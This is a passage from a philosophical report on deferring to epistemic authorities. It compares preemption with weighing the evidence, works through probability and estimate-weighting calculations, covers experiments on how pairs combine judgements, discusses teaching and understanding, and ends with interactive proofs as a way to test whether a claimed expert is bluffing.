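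Jäger replies that the problem arises only if anyone the subject considers an authority counts as one. If an authority must actually be in a much better position to know, racist leaders don't qualify, and their followers have no authoritative reason to believe them. He admits that this doesn't help people pick the right authorities. The member of the group would need to know that her leaders are frauds before she could use the definition.

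Grundmann concedes that preemption offers no sure way out of such a group, but he doubts that laypeople would often escape by thinking for themselves. Under Stalin, an ordinary citizen was unlikely to see that Lysenko's theories were fraudulent. Biologists could see it, and preemption would not have stopped them, since it doesn't apply between experts. Grundmann thinks a policy can be the best in general even if it fails under these extreme conditions.

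Weighing the evidence wouldn't immediately free the white supremacist from her views either, because nearly all her evidence comes from the group. But it would let her learn from new experiences. Suppose she takes a job beside a man whom her group despises, and finds him honest and clever. If she weighs evidence, this counts a little against her leaders, and more experiences like it could eventually change her mind. Lackey points out that preemption screens off later evidence as well as earlier. On Grundmann's version, the member could still listen to outside experts, but she couldn't use what she had seen for herself if she took her leaders to be authorities on the matter. This is a serious problem, because first-hand experience may be the only contrary evidence that such a group can't keep from its members.

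Lackey also asks what happens to people who stop trusting an authority they have relied on completely, since they will have gathered no evidence of their own and drawn no connections between their beliefs. Grundmann answers that they can usually turn to other authorities. He worries more that the community would run out of experts if laypeople never practised reasoning, and he wants them to practise for that reason and for the sake of understanding. In *Preemption and the Problem of the Predatory Expert*, Lackey later raised the problem of experts who exploit the trust placed in them.

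### Four thousand pills an hour

Zagzebski discusses a doctor who tells a patient to take 4,000 pills an hour for the rest of her life. If the patient has to replace her own reasons with the doctor's judgement, it seems that she must take the pills.

Zagzebski replies that the patient can stop treating the doctor as an authority, because she trusts her belief that nobody should take so many pills more than her judgement that he is one. Zagzebski also applies her theory to the Catholic Church, and allows something similar for single doctrines. A member may conclude after careful reflection that the Church is no more likely than she is to be right about a particular teaching. A member who often concludes this will have less and less reason to regard the Church as an authority.

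Lackey thinks this reply gives up preemption. The prescription looks absurd only because of what the patient already knows about pills, and the doctor's word was supposed to replace those reasons. If she compares them with his claim to decide whether he is still an authority, she is weighing evidence. A defender of weighing would also advise following an authority unless there is strong evidence that it has gone wrong.

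Grundmann agrees with Lackey about Zagzebski's reply. Once Fred knows about the red light, he can't use the redness of the widgets as evidence that his colleague was wrong about the lighting, however vivid the red is. Similarly, people can't discredit an authority using reasons that the authority has cancelled. Those reasons can still make a claim *feel* absurd, just as an optical illusion persists after people learn the truth. But to reject the prescription, the patient needs outside evidence, such as what other doctors prescribe.

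Grundmann also denies that absurd-sounding claims are usually false. If a rope fits tightly around the equator, and someone adds 12 metres to it and lifts it evenly all the way round, most people expect almost no gap between rope and ground. The gap would be 1.9 metres, because lengthening a circle increases its radius by the added length divided by 2π, whatever its original size. The collapse of the World Trade Center is a case with political consequences. The towers took between 14 and 16 seconds to fall, and an object dropped from the top would have taken about 9. Many laypeople found the collapse so fast that they suspected a planned demolition, but simulations showed that experts should have expected it. Expert claims are often new and hard to take in, so Grundmann thinks they will tend to strike laypeople as false even when they are true.

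This is a good reason to distrust the feeling in physics, where ordinary experience is a poor guide, but a weaker one when the claim is about something people have long experience of, such as how much medicine a person can take. Under Raz's distinction between clear and great mistakes, the patient could also reject the prescription without checking every dose her doctor recommends.

Many people will find one consequence of Grundmann's answer hard to accept. He concedes that it could be rational for a patient in an isolated community, who may have no such outside evidence, to believe the doctor. He considers whether the danger might change this, since a person whose life is at stake could reasonably ask for more than one doctor's opinion before believing or acting. But he notes that the same would apply to any risky treatment, including one that sounded normal. On the total evidence view,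 the patient's knowledge of what ordinary amounts of food and medicine do to people would count directly against the prescription, which is surely the better result in this case.

### Experts as advisers

Lackey concludes that people should never let an expert's word replace their own reasons. She thinks they should treat experts as advisers and weigh their opinions along with the other evidence. Her model is the expert witness. Jurors often hear experts for both sides and have to reach a verdict on all the evidence, and they would have little to do if one expert's word settled the matter.

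An adviser also has to be able to answer questions. Lackey describes Matilda, an experienced cancer specialist whose colleague Nancy studied Derek's scans while Matilda was away. Nancy has time to tell her only that Derek has pancreatic cancer, and Matilda repeats this to him as a plain fact. Matilda knows it is true because Nancy is reliable, but Lackey thinks she isn't in a position to say it as his specialist, since she couldn't answer if he asked what the scans showed. If experts only had to supply the right belief, Matilda would have done nothing wrong. The case is a good argument that specialists should be able to explain their opinions, but it doesn't show that Derek should weigh his own ideas about the scans against Nancy's diagnosis.

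Lackey thinks that advisers are easier to identify than authorities, because laypeople can judge who explains things clearly, listens well and keeps an open mind. Laypeople can judge these qualities, but Lackey agrees that an adviser must also be reliable. In the German debate about diesel fumes, Köhler explained himself more clearly than Wichmann but was probably wrong. A layperson who can't tell which of two advisers is more reliable may therefore choose the one who explains things better over the more reliable one.

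Jäger reports that Rico Hauswald also rejects preemption in every case. A subject may know that her reason is better than the authority's, and she would then lose by replacing it. Jäger and Dormandy take a middle position. They think that preemption can be appropriate, for example when the subject is completely clueless and knows the authority is highly reliable, but that it isn't part of what it means to have an authority.

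The three positions give a patient the following advice if the surgeon is highly reliable and she knows it.

| Position | If she knows nothing about knees | If she knows a fair amount about knees |
|---|---|---|
| Preempt whenever there is an authority | Adopt his view | Adopt his view and set her own reasons aside |
| Preempt only when clueless | Adopt his view | Weigh his view with her own reasons |
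| Never preempt | Weigh his view, which is almost all the evidence she has | Weigh his view with her own reasons |

The positions hardly differ in practice when a patient has no reasons of her own, because she has nothing to replace or weigh. They also differ little when the knowledge gap is very small, because the surgeon would then barely count as her authority. The dispute matters most for people who know enough to have an opinion but much less than the expert.

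Even if we reject preemption, such people would still have duties towards those who know more. Jarczewski (2025), in *Making sense of epistemic authority*, asks what these duties would be, given the ordinary rules of evidence and the danger that authorities will abuse their position. A patient who has read several good books about knees would at least have to give the surgeon's opinion more weight than her own, and she would need some way to decide how much more.

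## How much weight the subject's own view deserves as the gap grows

Suppose the surgeon says the operation will help and the patient thinks it won't. Before either of them looked into it, the two answers were equally likely. On questions like this, the surgeon is right 90% of the time and the patient 70% of the time, and their mistakes are independent. Out of 100 such questions, only the surgeon will be right on 27, and only the patient will be right on 7. So when they disagree, the chance that the surgeon is right is 27 in 34, or 79%.

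If *a* is the authority's reliability and *s* is the subject's, the chance that the authority is right when they disagree is

*a*(1 − *s*) / [*a*(1 − *s*) + *s*(1 − *a*)].

| Authority's reliability | Subject's reliability | Chance the authority is right when they disagree | Chance the authority is right when they agree |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 78% | 53% | 93% |
| 90% | 70% | 79% | 95% |
| 99% | 70% | 98% | 99.6% |

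In every row the authority is more likely to be right, so a subject who has to pick an answer should pick the authority's, as the track record argument for preemption implies. A wider gap only makes her more confident in that choice. But her own view still affects how confident she should be, as Dormandy's objection to preemption suggests. If the patient ignores her own view and trusts the surgeon's 90%, she will be too confident when they disagree and not confident enough when they agree.

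A patient's confidence matters when she decides what to do. Suppose that having a useless operation would be three times as bad as missing a useful one. She should then have the operation only if it is more than 75% likely to help. If a surgeon who is right 90% of the time recommends it, the likelihood is above 75% even when she disagrees with him. In the first row of the table, the authority's 53% is well below that threshold.

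The figures also depend on the surgeon's and the patient's mistakes being independent. If the surgeon is wrong only when an X-ray would mislead anyone, the patient will be wrong in those cases too, so the surgeon will be right whenever they disagree.

The patient should side with herself only if her evidence on this question is unusually strong. Someone who is right 70% of the time overall may be right 95% of the time on questions of a particular kind. If she disagrees on one of those with an authority who is right 90% of the time, she has a 68% chance of being right. If the authority is right 99% of the time, she would have to be right more than 99% of the time on such questions to justify siding with herself.

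### Judging the disagreement in advance

Almost any evidence can seem strong to someone who has just reasoned from it. Elga (2006), in *Reflection and Disagreement*, offers a rule that avoids this problem. When someone learns that an adviser disagrees with her, she should be as confident that she is right as she would have been, before thinking the question through, that she would be right in a disagreement like this one. For the patient whose surgeon is right 90% of the time, that probability is 21%.

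Elga's argument is mainly about equals. Two friends judge a long series of horse races, and one of them is 70% confident that she is right whenever they disagree. By the end she will be almost certain that she has the better record and is therefore the better judge, without having learned who won any of the races. Elga calls this absurd. The same thing would happen to a patient who expected the surgeon to be right in 79% of their disagreements but treated each one as a coin toss. After a hundred disagreements, she would think she had been right about fifty times and conclude that he knew no more than she did.

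The rule allows for what she learns about the circumstances. If she knows that her friend can't think straight in hot weather, and the day is hot, she can trust herself more. Elga also discusses David Christensen's example of two friends who divide the bill for a modest dinner, where one gets $28 and the other gets $280. The first friend can reasonably favour her own answer, because she would have expected in advance to be right in any dispute where the other answer looked insane to her. But if her friend finds $28 equally insane, and each of them has been wrong in about half of such disputes, she should go back to 50% confidence in her own answer.

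A patient who finds a surgeon's claim absurd should therefore ask how often people like her are right when they find a surgeon's claim absurd. Elga doesn't say how to judge this. He considers it a huge problem that differs from one field to the next.

### Estimating a quantity

With a number, the subject can move part of the way towards the authority. Suppose the patient asks how long she will need a walking stick after the operation. The surgeon says 6 weeks, and she expects 11. Neither tends to guess too high or too low, their errors are independent, and her typical error is twice his. (The typical error here is the standard deviation, which counts large misses more heavily than small ones.)

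If the authority's typical error is 1 and the subject's is *k*, a simple average of their estimates has a typical error of √(1 + *k*²)/2. This is smaller than the authority's error only if *k* is less than √3, or about 1.73. The patient's typical error is twice the surgeon's, so she would do better to adopt his estimate of 6 weeks than to average the two. She would do better still to give her own estimate the best weight, 1/(1 + *k*²), which is 20% here and yields a combined estimate of 7 weeks.

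| Subject's typical error, compared with the authority's | Best weight on the subject's estimate | Typical error with the best weight | Typical error of a plain average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal | 50% | 0.71 | 0.71 |
| 2 times | 20% | 0.89 | 1.12 |
| 3 times | 10% | 0.95 | 1.58 |
| 10 times | 1% | 0.995 | 5.02 |

Bednarik and Schultze (2015), in *The effectiveness of imperfect weighting in advice taking*, derive the same weights and conclude that neither person's estimate should ever get zero weight. In principle, the total evidence view is right about estimates like these. But when the subject's error is ten times the authority's, the subject's view can improve the result by only half a percent, and only if the authority gives it almost exactly the right weight.

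The subject loses much more by giving her own estimate too much weight than by giving it too little. Combining it with the authority's estimate improves on the authority's alone only if she gives hers less than twice its best weight. If her typical error is ten times the authority's, that limit is about 2%. If she gives her estimate 10%, which may feel modest, the combined estimate will have a typical error 35% larger than the authority's. So a subject who knows that the gap is very wide, but not exactly how wide, will usually do best to ignore her own estimate.

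Bednarik and Schultze also work out what happens when people misjudge the gap. In one of their examples, a person overestimates her accuracy relative to her adviser's by a factor of three. She would do better to adopt his estimate than to use her mistaken weights if he is substantially more accurate, and better to take a plain average if the two are about equally accurate. Over a sizeable range of gaps and misjudgements, though, imperfect weights still give more accurate results than either alternative.

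### Errors in common

The surgeon and the patient may also make some of the same errors. If she gets an infection that neither of them foresaw, both estimates will be too low for the same reason. Let *r* be the correlation between their errors, which is 0 if the errors are unrelated and 1 if they rise and fall exactly together. The best weight on the subject's estimate is then

(1 − *rk*) / (1 + *k*² − 2*rk*).

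The subject's own view deserves no weight when *r*, the correlation between the two parties' errors, equals 1/*k*, the authority's typical error divided by the subject's. If a patient's typical error is twice the surgeon's, her estimate deserves no weight at a correlation of 0.5.

A correlation of exactly 1/*k* arises when the subject's estimate is the authority's estimate plus unrelated mistakes of her own. For example, a medical student might use the same X-ray and method as the surgeon but sometimes misread the scale. Her estimate contains all his errors as well as her own, so it can't help correct his. This is close to the situation Grundmann describes, in which the expert has already considered all the layperson's evidence and reasons better from it.

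How much weight the subject's view deserves depends on what it contains as well as on the size of the knowledge gap. A surgeon's student may be nearly as accurate as he is, yet her view may deserve no weight if she only repeats his reasoning with a few extra mistakes. A much less accurate patient's view may deserve some weight because she knows how she recovered from an earlier operation and he doesn't.

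If the correlation is higher than 1/*k*, the best weight is negative, and the subject should adjust the authority's estimate away from her own. With a correlation of 0.8, the patient who expected 11 weeks should lower the surgeon's 6 weeks to about 4.3. She would be unwise to try this, even though the math is correct, because she can't measure the correlation from one operation.

The calculation also assumes that neither person is biased. Yaniv et al. (2012) describe an estimate as the sum of the truth, a random error and a constant bias, and note that averaging reduces the random error. If both people always guess three weeks too low, their average will also be three weeks too low. The subject's bias can help cancel the authority's only if the two err in opposite directions.

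### Adopting an expert's probabilities

Experts often give a probability instead of a verdict, and philosophers have tried to state when a subject should make it her own. Elga says that he defers completely to his weather forecaster. If he learns that her probability of rain is 60%, his becomes 60% too. In symbols, where P stands for his probabilities and P′ for hers,

P(*H* | the adviser has P′) = P′(*H*).

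This makes sense only if the forecaster has all of Elga's information about the weather. Suppose he has been secretly seeding the clouds, and she puts the chance of rain at 5%. He should then adopt the probability she would give if she knew about the seeding. If *X* is his extra information, the rule becomes

P(*H* | the adviser has P′) = P′(*H* | *X*).

In *Two mistakes about credence and chance* (2004), the philosopher Ned Hall distinguishes two reasons for deferring that roughly match these rules. A *database expert* deserves deference because she knows everything the subject knows and more, so the subject can adopt her probability as it stands. An *analyst expert* deserves it because she is better at judging what evidence supports. The subject must first give her any evidence she lacks, then adopt the probability she reaches. In this report's terms, the subject faces an information gap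 with a database expert and a skill gap with an analyst expert.

Suppose a patient's knee swells after an operation, and there is a 50% chance that it is infected. After a blood test, her doctor lowers the chance to 10%. He doesn't know that she has been waking up feverish, which on its own would have raised the chance to 70%. If the two pieces of evidence are independent, together they put the chance at 21%. She should still agree with him that she probably has no infection. But if antibiotics are worth taking whenever the chance is above 15%, she should take them, though she wouldn't if she relied on his estimate. Once she tells him about the fever, he can arrive at 21% himself, and she can safely adopt his answer.

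*Deference Done Better* (Dorst, Levinstein and colleagues, 2021) defines deference by decisions like this one. A person defers to an expert if, for any decision, she would rather use the expert's probabilities than her own. Until the doctor knows about the fever, the patient doesn't defer to him in this sense, because she would do better to decide about the antibiotics on her own evidence.

They propose this test because the simple rule of matching an expert's probabilities fails when the expert is *modest*, meaning uncertain whether her own opinions are the ones that deserve deference. A subject who supposes that certain opinions are the expert's must, on that supposition, be certain that they are. But matching would also require the subject to copy the expert's doubts about this, and the subject can't be both certain and uncertain.

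Under an earlier repair, the subject adopts the opinions the expert would have if she learned that her own opinions were the expert ones. Dorst and colleagues show that this rule is too permissive. In their example there are two possibilities, and the expert always gives the true one a probability of 20%. If she learned that her own opinions were the expert ones, she could work out which possibility was true, so the rule allows deference to her. Yet anyone who let her bet on their behalf would lose every time.

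The replacement is a principle called *Total Trust*. If the subject learns only that the expert's estimate of some quantity is at least *t*, her own estimate should be at least *t* as well:

E(*X* | the expert's estimate of *X* is at least *t*) ≥ *t*.

A patient who learns only that her surgeon puts the chance of success at 80% or more should put it at 80% or more herself, but she doesn't have to match his exact figure. Dorst and colleagues prove that a subject follows this principle for every quantity if and only if she would let the expert's probabilities guide every decision. They also prove that both conditions are equivalent to expecting the expert's estimates to be more accurate than her own on any reasonable measure. *A global accuracy characterisation of trust* (2023) develops a version of this result for measures that score all of a person's estimates together.

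Few real experts pass such a demanding test on every question. Elga thinks complete deference is rarely reasonable, since he would stop trusting his forecaster if she predicted a rain of eggplants. Dorst and colleagues suggest limiting deference to particular questions, so a person can defer to a forecaster about tomorrow's weather but not about whether to throw out old bananas. Their test also lets the subject keep her own values. *A Decision-Theoretic Approach for Managing Misalignment* (2025) points out that when an expert's values differ from the subject's, trusting the expert's probabilities no longer guarantees that the subject should let the expert decide.

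### When the subject has no opinion to combine

When the gap is very wide, the subject may not have the opinions these rules require. Roussos (2020), in *Expert deference as a belief revision schema*, imagines someone who opens a weather app and is completely surprised to learn that there is a 30% chance of a hurricane in London on Thursday. On the standard Bayesian method, their new probability depends on how likely they thought a hurricane was beforehand, and on how likely they thought the app was to report exactly 30% if a hurricane was coming and if it wasn't. Most people have never considered either question. Even if they had, Roussos doubts that their guesses should affect the new probability, since they know so little about hurricanes.

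Roussos proposes treating the expert's probability as a direct constraint on what the subject believes afterwards, which doesn't require the subject to have had an earlier opinion. Adopting the expert's probability works well if the expert is *calibrated*, meaning that events the expert calls 30% likely happen 30% of the time. Roussos admits that real experts aren't perfectly calibrated, but he points out that laypeople don't know which way the errors run and should still expect to do better with the expert's probability than with their own.

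He also accepts that this kind of deference can't settle disagreements between experts. *No One Can Serve Two Epistemic Masters* considers a subject who would match Al's probability if she knew only his, match Bert's if she knew only his, and take a weighted average if she knew both. She contradicts herself unless Al and Bert can never disagree. Suppose the highest probability either might give is 90%. When Al gives 90%, her weighted average must come out at 90% on average across the figures Bert might give. Bert's figures must then average 90% too, and since he never goes higher, he must say 90% whenever Al does. The same reasoning then applies to the next highest figure, and so on down.

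Averaging can also be too cautious when people have separate evidence. If the 90% surgeon and the 70% patient both think the operation will help, averaging their probabilities gives 80%, but the correct answer is 95%.

### Pairs who share their confidence

In conversation, people rarely know each other's error rates, so they decide whom to believe from remarks like "I'm fairly sure." Bahrami, Olsen and colleagues (2010) tested how well this works in *Optimally interacting minds*. Two people each saw two very brief displays, one of which contained a patch with slightly more contrast than the rest. Each privately chose the display they thought contained the patch, and if they disagreed, they talked until they reached a joint decision. The researchers used the private choices to calculate each person's *sensitivity*, which is higher for people who can detect smaller differences in contrast.

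They compared four models of what the partners could share. If the partners' sensitivities are *s*₁ and *s*₂, the models predict the following.

| What the pair uses | Best sensitivity the pair can reach | Partners at 1 and 0.8 | Partners at 1 and 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choices only, with a coin toss to settle disagreements | (*s*₁ + *s*₂)/2 | 0.90 | 0.65 |
| Choices, and knowledge of who is better | The larger of *s*₁ and *s*₂ | 1.00 | 1.00 |
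| Choices and confidence | (*s*₁ + *s*₂)/√2 | 1.27 | 0.92 |
| What each partner saw and how reliable it is | √(*s*₁² + *s*₂²) | 1.28 | 1.04 |

In the last model, which is the ideal combination from the previous calculations, a weaker partner always helps a little. But if the partners share only their confidence, the pair beats its better member only when the weaker partner's sensitivity is more than about 41% (exactly √2 − 1) of the stronger's.

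The cricket umpires in *What failure in collective decision-making tells us about metacognition* show why. Qodrat thinks the bowler's foot crossed the line, and Jalal thinks it didn't. Qodrat had the clearer view, but the foot looked to him only just over the line. Jalal had a poor view, but the foot looked to him well behind it. Both might say they are fairly sure, and neither can tell from this how good the other's view was. People who share only their confidence therefore give the weaker partner too much weight. If one person's typical error is ten times the other's, the weaker partner gets about 9% of the weight, when the best share is about 1%. At the 41% limit, the weaker partner gets twice the best share.

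The results fitted this model well. Fifteen pairs whose members had similar sensitivities were significantly more sensitive together than their better members were alone. In a second experiment, with 11 pairs, the researchers secretly added visual noise to one partner's display on some trials. The benefit disappeared when only one partner's display was noisy, and most pairs with a ratio below 0.4 did worse than their better member alone. Partners who could see each other's choices but not talk did no better than the better partner alone, even though they learned the correct answer after every trial. Partners who could talk still gained without being told the correct answers.

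Bahrami and colleagues conclude that people with very different sensitivities should rely entirely on the better one. This may go too far for a patient and her surgeon. The noise in the experiment changed from trial to trial without warning, so the partners couldn't have known whom to discount. The patient, by contrast, knows the surgeon is better at reading X-rays. The partners also had nothing to tell each other except how sure they were of what they had seen.

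Later experiments support the limit but suggest that talking is not always necessary. In *Haptic communication optimises joint decisions and affords implicit confidence sharing* (2019), partners communicated by touch, and pairs with a ratio above 0.4 again did significantly better than their better member. Bownds (2012) describes a study in which the psychologist Asher Koriat obtained the same kind of benefit without interaction, by always taking the more confident person's answer. *Does interaction matter?* found that this method was as accurate as talking for equal partners but less accurate for unequal ones. Partners who talked seem to have judged how far to trust each other's confidence, which helped them give less weight to the weaker partner's view.

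Confidence can also mislead both partners. According to *How trait confidence and communication shape dyadic decision outcomes and confidence matching*, Koriat found that pairs kept relying on confidence even when it led them to the wrong answer, and they then did worse than individuals. On a question like the Monty Hall problem, which most people get wrong, the more confident partner may well be the one who has missed the difficulty.

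### How people weigh a better judge

People may not adjust for the gap even when they know about it. Mahmoodi, Bang and colleagues (2015), in *Equality bias impairs collective decision-making across cultures*, studied pairs in Denmark, Iran and China. Participants gave their own and their partner's opinions nearly equal weight, however much their abilities differed. They did so even when the researchers told them how large the gap was or paid them for joint accuracy.

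Giving two people's views equal weight lowers accuracy slightly when they are almost equally reliable and much more when they aren't. If they settle yes-or-no disagreements by a coin toss, their joint accuracy is the average of their separate accuracies. An 80% judge and a 78% judge will be right 79% of the time, one percentage point less than if they always followed the better judge. A 99% judge and a 70% judge will be right 84.5% of the time, which is 14.5 points less.

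*Making better decisions in groups* suggests that people may treat each other as equals to avoid conflict or to share responsibility for difficult decisions. Making everyone more assertive doesn't solve the problem. *Oxytocin Effect on Collective Decision Making* reports earlier research in which testosterone made both members of a pair rely more on themselves. That should have helped in the case of the better partner, but the worse partner also became more self-reliant, and the pairs performed worse.

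People who receive advice and then decide alone tend to make a different mistake, giving other people's estimates too little weight. *Seeking advice* describes this as the most consistent finding in research on advice. One explanation is that people know the reasons for their own estimates but have much less access to the adviser's. If so, a subject may give her own view extra weight because it is the only one whose reasons she has heard, even though hearing them doesn't make them any better.

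Jack Soll and Richard Larrick compared averaging two people's estimates with choosing the one that seems better. As Bednarik and Schultze report, they found that averaging usually works better, unless one person is much more accurate and it is easy to tell which. In four experiments, however, people chose a single estimate in close to half the cases and averaged in only about a fifth. Choosing makes sense for a patient who knows that her surgeon is much better informed, provided that she chooses his estimate, but two surgeons of similar skill would do better to average theirs.

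## Explanation and questioning across a knowledge gap

The rules for weighing two opinions treat the patient's and the surgeon's views as fixed. But if the two can talk, either may learn something and change their mind.

In *Expert-Oriented Abilities vs. Novice-Oriented Abilities*, Croce imagines losing his glasses and hearing a bird that sounds like a red cardinal. He asks his sister, who knows nothing about birdsong but can see a bright red bird in the tree, and she says it is a red cardinal. Suppose the bird is as likely to be a cardinal as not, he is right about songs 80% of the time, and she is right about birds she sees 90% of the time. If he drops his own evidence and adopts her answer, he should be 90% sure. If they combine the song and the sighting, and their mistakes are independent, both should be 97% sure, so the sister learns something too, even though she is the authority here.

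Questions can also reveal mistakes. In *The social fabric of understanding*, Jäger and Malfatti (2020) point out that a layperson can lead an expert to rethink a claim the expert thought self-evident. If the patient asks how her X-ray compares with the one from five years ago, the surgeon may realise that he never sent for the old one. She doesn't need to know anything about cartilage to ask. Jäger and Malfatti add that laypeople can't help experts as reliably as experts can help them.

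In *Episztemikus tekintély* (Hungarian for "epistemic authority"), Forrai argues that philosophers have largely neglected cases where people communicate with an authority, and that people shouldn't preempt in some of these cases. The best-known argument of this kind is about understanding.

### Understanding as a reason not to preempt

In another of Croce's examples, someone believes that tuna tartare has to be baked for half an hour. A chef tells him not to cook it. If he simply adopts her belief, he will be right that the tuna should be raw, but he still won't know how to cut it or what to serve with it.

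Jäger argues that preemption can't explain how authorities help people understand things. To understand a question, a person has to see how much each reason for and against an answer counts. The patient's new job may be a fairly good reason to doubt that she needs the operation, while her neighbour's recovery may be a poor one. If she sets both aside because the surgeon has given a verdict, she won't find out which reason was better. Jäger observes that teachers usually want pupils to see where their own reasoning was right and where it went wrong, rather than replace it with the teacher's verdict.

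Croce's model is the *Socratic authority*, who works on people's reasons and may not supply an answer. He illustrates the method with a boy who thinks that boats float because fish see the boats' shadows and hold the boats up. His grandmother asks how many fish are under a huge yacht in the harbour, and he says there must be hundreds. She asks why, then, no fishermen are trying to catch them. While he is wondering about this, she asks whether fish also hold him up when he lies in the water. He says that just the water makes him float, and he gives up his theory.

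The grandmother hasn't told him anything about boats, so he has nothing to defer to. Croce points out that the boy doesn't even need to believe she knows more than he does. This makes the method attractive for people who can't tell an authority from a fraud, since they can judge the result for themselves. But it works only with what the subject already knows, such as the boy's memories of seeing fishermen and floating in the sea. The patient has no comparable experience of cartilage, and the surgeon can't teach her to read an X-ray by asking questions alone.

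Plato's Socrates often used questions to show people that their beliefs conflict. Euthyphro begins the dialogue named after him certain that he knows what piety is, and ends up admitting that he can't say what he means. Jäger and Malfatti call his original state an *illusion of balance*, in which a person thinks that his beliefs fit together when they don't. Socrates can expose the conflict without knowing which of the beliefs is false, so a Socratic authority may not need to know the answer. But Euthyphro leaves without a better account of piety, and a patient deciding about an operation needs more help than he got.

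In *Replies to Christoph Jäger and Elizabeth Fricker*, Zagzebski (2016) defends preemption against Jäger. As Croce reports her reply, a layperson can see nothing about a bird that an ornithologist hasn't already noticed, so it is an illusion to think that the layperson's reasons would add support to the ornithologist's. This reply concerns getting the truth and doesn't explain how the layperson would come to understand anything. Elsewhere, Zagzebski has argued that testimony can't pass on understanding at all. If she is right, the patient won't get understanding from the surgeon's word, whether she lets it replace her own reasons or weighs it with them. The patient has to do some thinking herself, which, as Grundmann says, she can do after adopting the surgeon's conclusion.

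Jäger's argument therefore shows only that preemption is not enough for understanding, not that it prevents it. But because the patient already has her answer, she may not bother to ask what was wrong with her reasons.

Croce thinks people can sometimes preempt even when they want to understand. He relies on the philosopher Kenneth Boyd's distinction between easy and difficult understanding. A listener with some background gets easy understanding just by making sense of what someone says, while difficult understanding takes long effort. A child who thinks fish come up to breathe once a night, when nobody can catch them, can replace this theory with his grandmother's explanation. Croce holds that such a replacement is rational if the authority's understanding is broader or deeper, or shows better what matters, and is not worse in any of these respects.

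A student who has studied an old philosophical debate thoroughly may understand it more deeply than his professor does, even if she knows newer theories he has never heard of. If he replaced his understanding with hers, he would lose detail that could help him make sense of the new theories, so he should add what she tells him to what he already knows. A subject who understands almost nothing can start again from the authority's account without losing much.

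### Why the best teacher may not know the most

Croce separates the abilities that make someone an expert from those that make someone useful to a beginner. *Expert-oriented abilities*, such as curiosity and intellectual courage, help people find and solve new problems in their field. *Novice-oriented abilities* help a person respond to a particular learner. The simplest is noticing what the learner needs, and the hardest is Socrates' skill of leading people to an answer through questions. A person can have many of one kind and few of the other.

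Jäger and Malfatti think the most important novice-oriented ability is *epistemic empathy*, the ability to see how things look from another person's intellectual position. It doesn't require agreeing with them. In their main example, a man walking along the shore of Lake Constance in December sees what looks like a flock of flamingos. He calls the local ornithological society, says that wild flamingos don't live there, and asks whether the birds escaped from a zoo. The ornithologist works out that he thinks the lake is too cold for them. She tells him that the birds are wild and have settled there because winters have become milder. She doesn't explain climate change, because she can tell that he knows the basics.

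Her answer is short because she has found the one belief behind the caller's confusion. Someone who knew far more about flamingos but couldn't guess why he was surprised might have talked for an hour without clearing it up. Jäger and Malfatti accept that an explanation can succeed by luck, but they argue that nobody can reliably produce understanding in others without epistemic empathy.

They also say that the distance between two people can be too great for empathy to work. This is one reason the best teacher may be someone only a little ahead. For example, a child might work out 33 − 17 as 24 by always taking the smaller digit from the larger. A leading mathematician will see at once that the answer is wrong, but a primary school teacher who has met the same mistake every year will see which rule the child is following, and can ask him to add 17 and 24.

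A teacher may not even need to believe what she teaches. Jäger and Malfatti discuss a case of Malfatti's in which a teacher understands the theory that human activity is changing the climate but thinks it is false. She nevertheless presents it to her class as true. Assuming the theory is correct, her pupils come to understand the climate itself, but she doesn't, because she rejects the correct account of it. They can learn from her how the theory works, though they would be unwise to ask her whether it is true.

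### When an explanation is too easy

A clear explanation can also make people overestimate their ability to judge. The psychologist Lisa Scharrer and her colleagues call this the *easiness effect*. In their study *When Science Becomes Too Easy* (2017), laypeople read real articles about scientific findings, some written for the general public and others for experts. They agreed more with the claims in the popular articles and were more confident in their own judgement of them. *The Seduction of Easiness* (2012), an earlier paper by Scharrer and colleagues, reports two experiments in which people given texts that were easier to understand were more willing to rely on their own judgement instead of an expert's.

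A popular article may be right, but its writer has usually made it easier to read partly by leaving out the qualifications and unsolved problems that a reader would need to doubt it. A reader who understands every sentence may feel that she has assessed the argument, even though she hasn't heard the objections to it. A surgeon could guard against this by asking the patient to apply his explanation to a case he hasn't mentioned, such as her other knee. If she can't, she has probably followed his words without understanding the reasons behind them.

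An expert who addresses the public can't ask every reader such a question. Pérez-González and Jiménez-Buedo (2023), in *Non experts*, point out that philosophers usually ask how a novice should choose between experts, and rarely how an expert should choose between messages. They call the second problem the *expert/2-message problem*, and it is hard because novices differ in how well they can assess an argument or its source. If the easiness effect is general, a simple message will reach more people but encourage some of them to trust their own judgement too much, while a technical message will keep readers aware of their limits but lose many of them.

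Giving no explanation also has a drawback. Pérez-González and Jiménez-Buedo draw on the psychologist Hugo Mercier, whose review of persuasion research concludes that people tend to accept messages that fit what they already believe. Good arguments, however, can persuade them to accept conclusions that don't fit. A patient convinced that exercise would cure her knee may therefore reject an unexplained recommendation to operate, but accept it once the surgeon explains why exercise wouldn't help.

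### Questions that expose a bluffer

If the gap is too wide for an explanation, well-designed questions can still test whether someone knows what they claim to know. Suppose a man who can't tell red from green has two balls that look identical to him, and a friend says that one is red and the other green. He shows her one in each hand, puts them behind his back, and tosses a coin to decide whether to swap them. Then he shows them again and asks which is which. If the balls really differ in colour, she can always tell. If they are identical, she can only guess, and she will be right half the time. Her chance of guessing right 20 times in a row is 1 in 2²⁰, or about one in a million.

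The man still can't see the colours, but he hasn't had to trust her. He can test her because he knows whether he swapped the balls, and she can't see him do it.

But the test shows him only that his friend can tell the balls apart, not that one is red and the other green. If one ball had a small scratch that he hadn't noticed, she could pass without seeing any colours.

Computer scientists have developed this idea into a general theory of *interactive proofs*, in which a verifier with limited computing power questions a prover with unlimited power. An honest prover must be able to convince the verifier of a true claim with high probability, and no prover, however clever or dishonest, can have more than a small probability of convincing the verifier of a false one.

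In 1990 Adi Shamir, building on work by Carsten Lund, Lance Fortnow, Howard Karloff and Noam Nisan, proved that interactive proofs exist for every problem a computer can solve with a moderate amount of memory, meaning an amount that grows no faster than a fixed power of the problem's size. This holds even if solving the problem would take an astronomically long time. One such problem is whether the next player can force a win from a given position in the game Hex, on a board of any size. The verifier can check the answer without being able to play Hex well.

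The main trick is to make a lying prover tell one lie after another until the last is easy to check. Suppose the prover claims to know the sum of a formula over every possible setting of 100 on-off switches, a sum of about 10³⁰ terms. The verifier checks this claim as follows.

1. She asks for the sum as a short formula in which the first switch is left as an unknown, *x*. Its values at *x* = 0 and *x* = 1 must add up to the total he claimed.
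2. She picks a random number, puts it in place of *x*, and asks him to prove that the resulting value is correct.
3. She repeats this for each of the other switches. At the end only a single value of the original formula remains, and she works it out herself.

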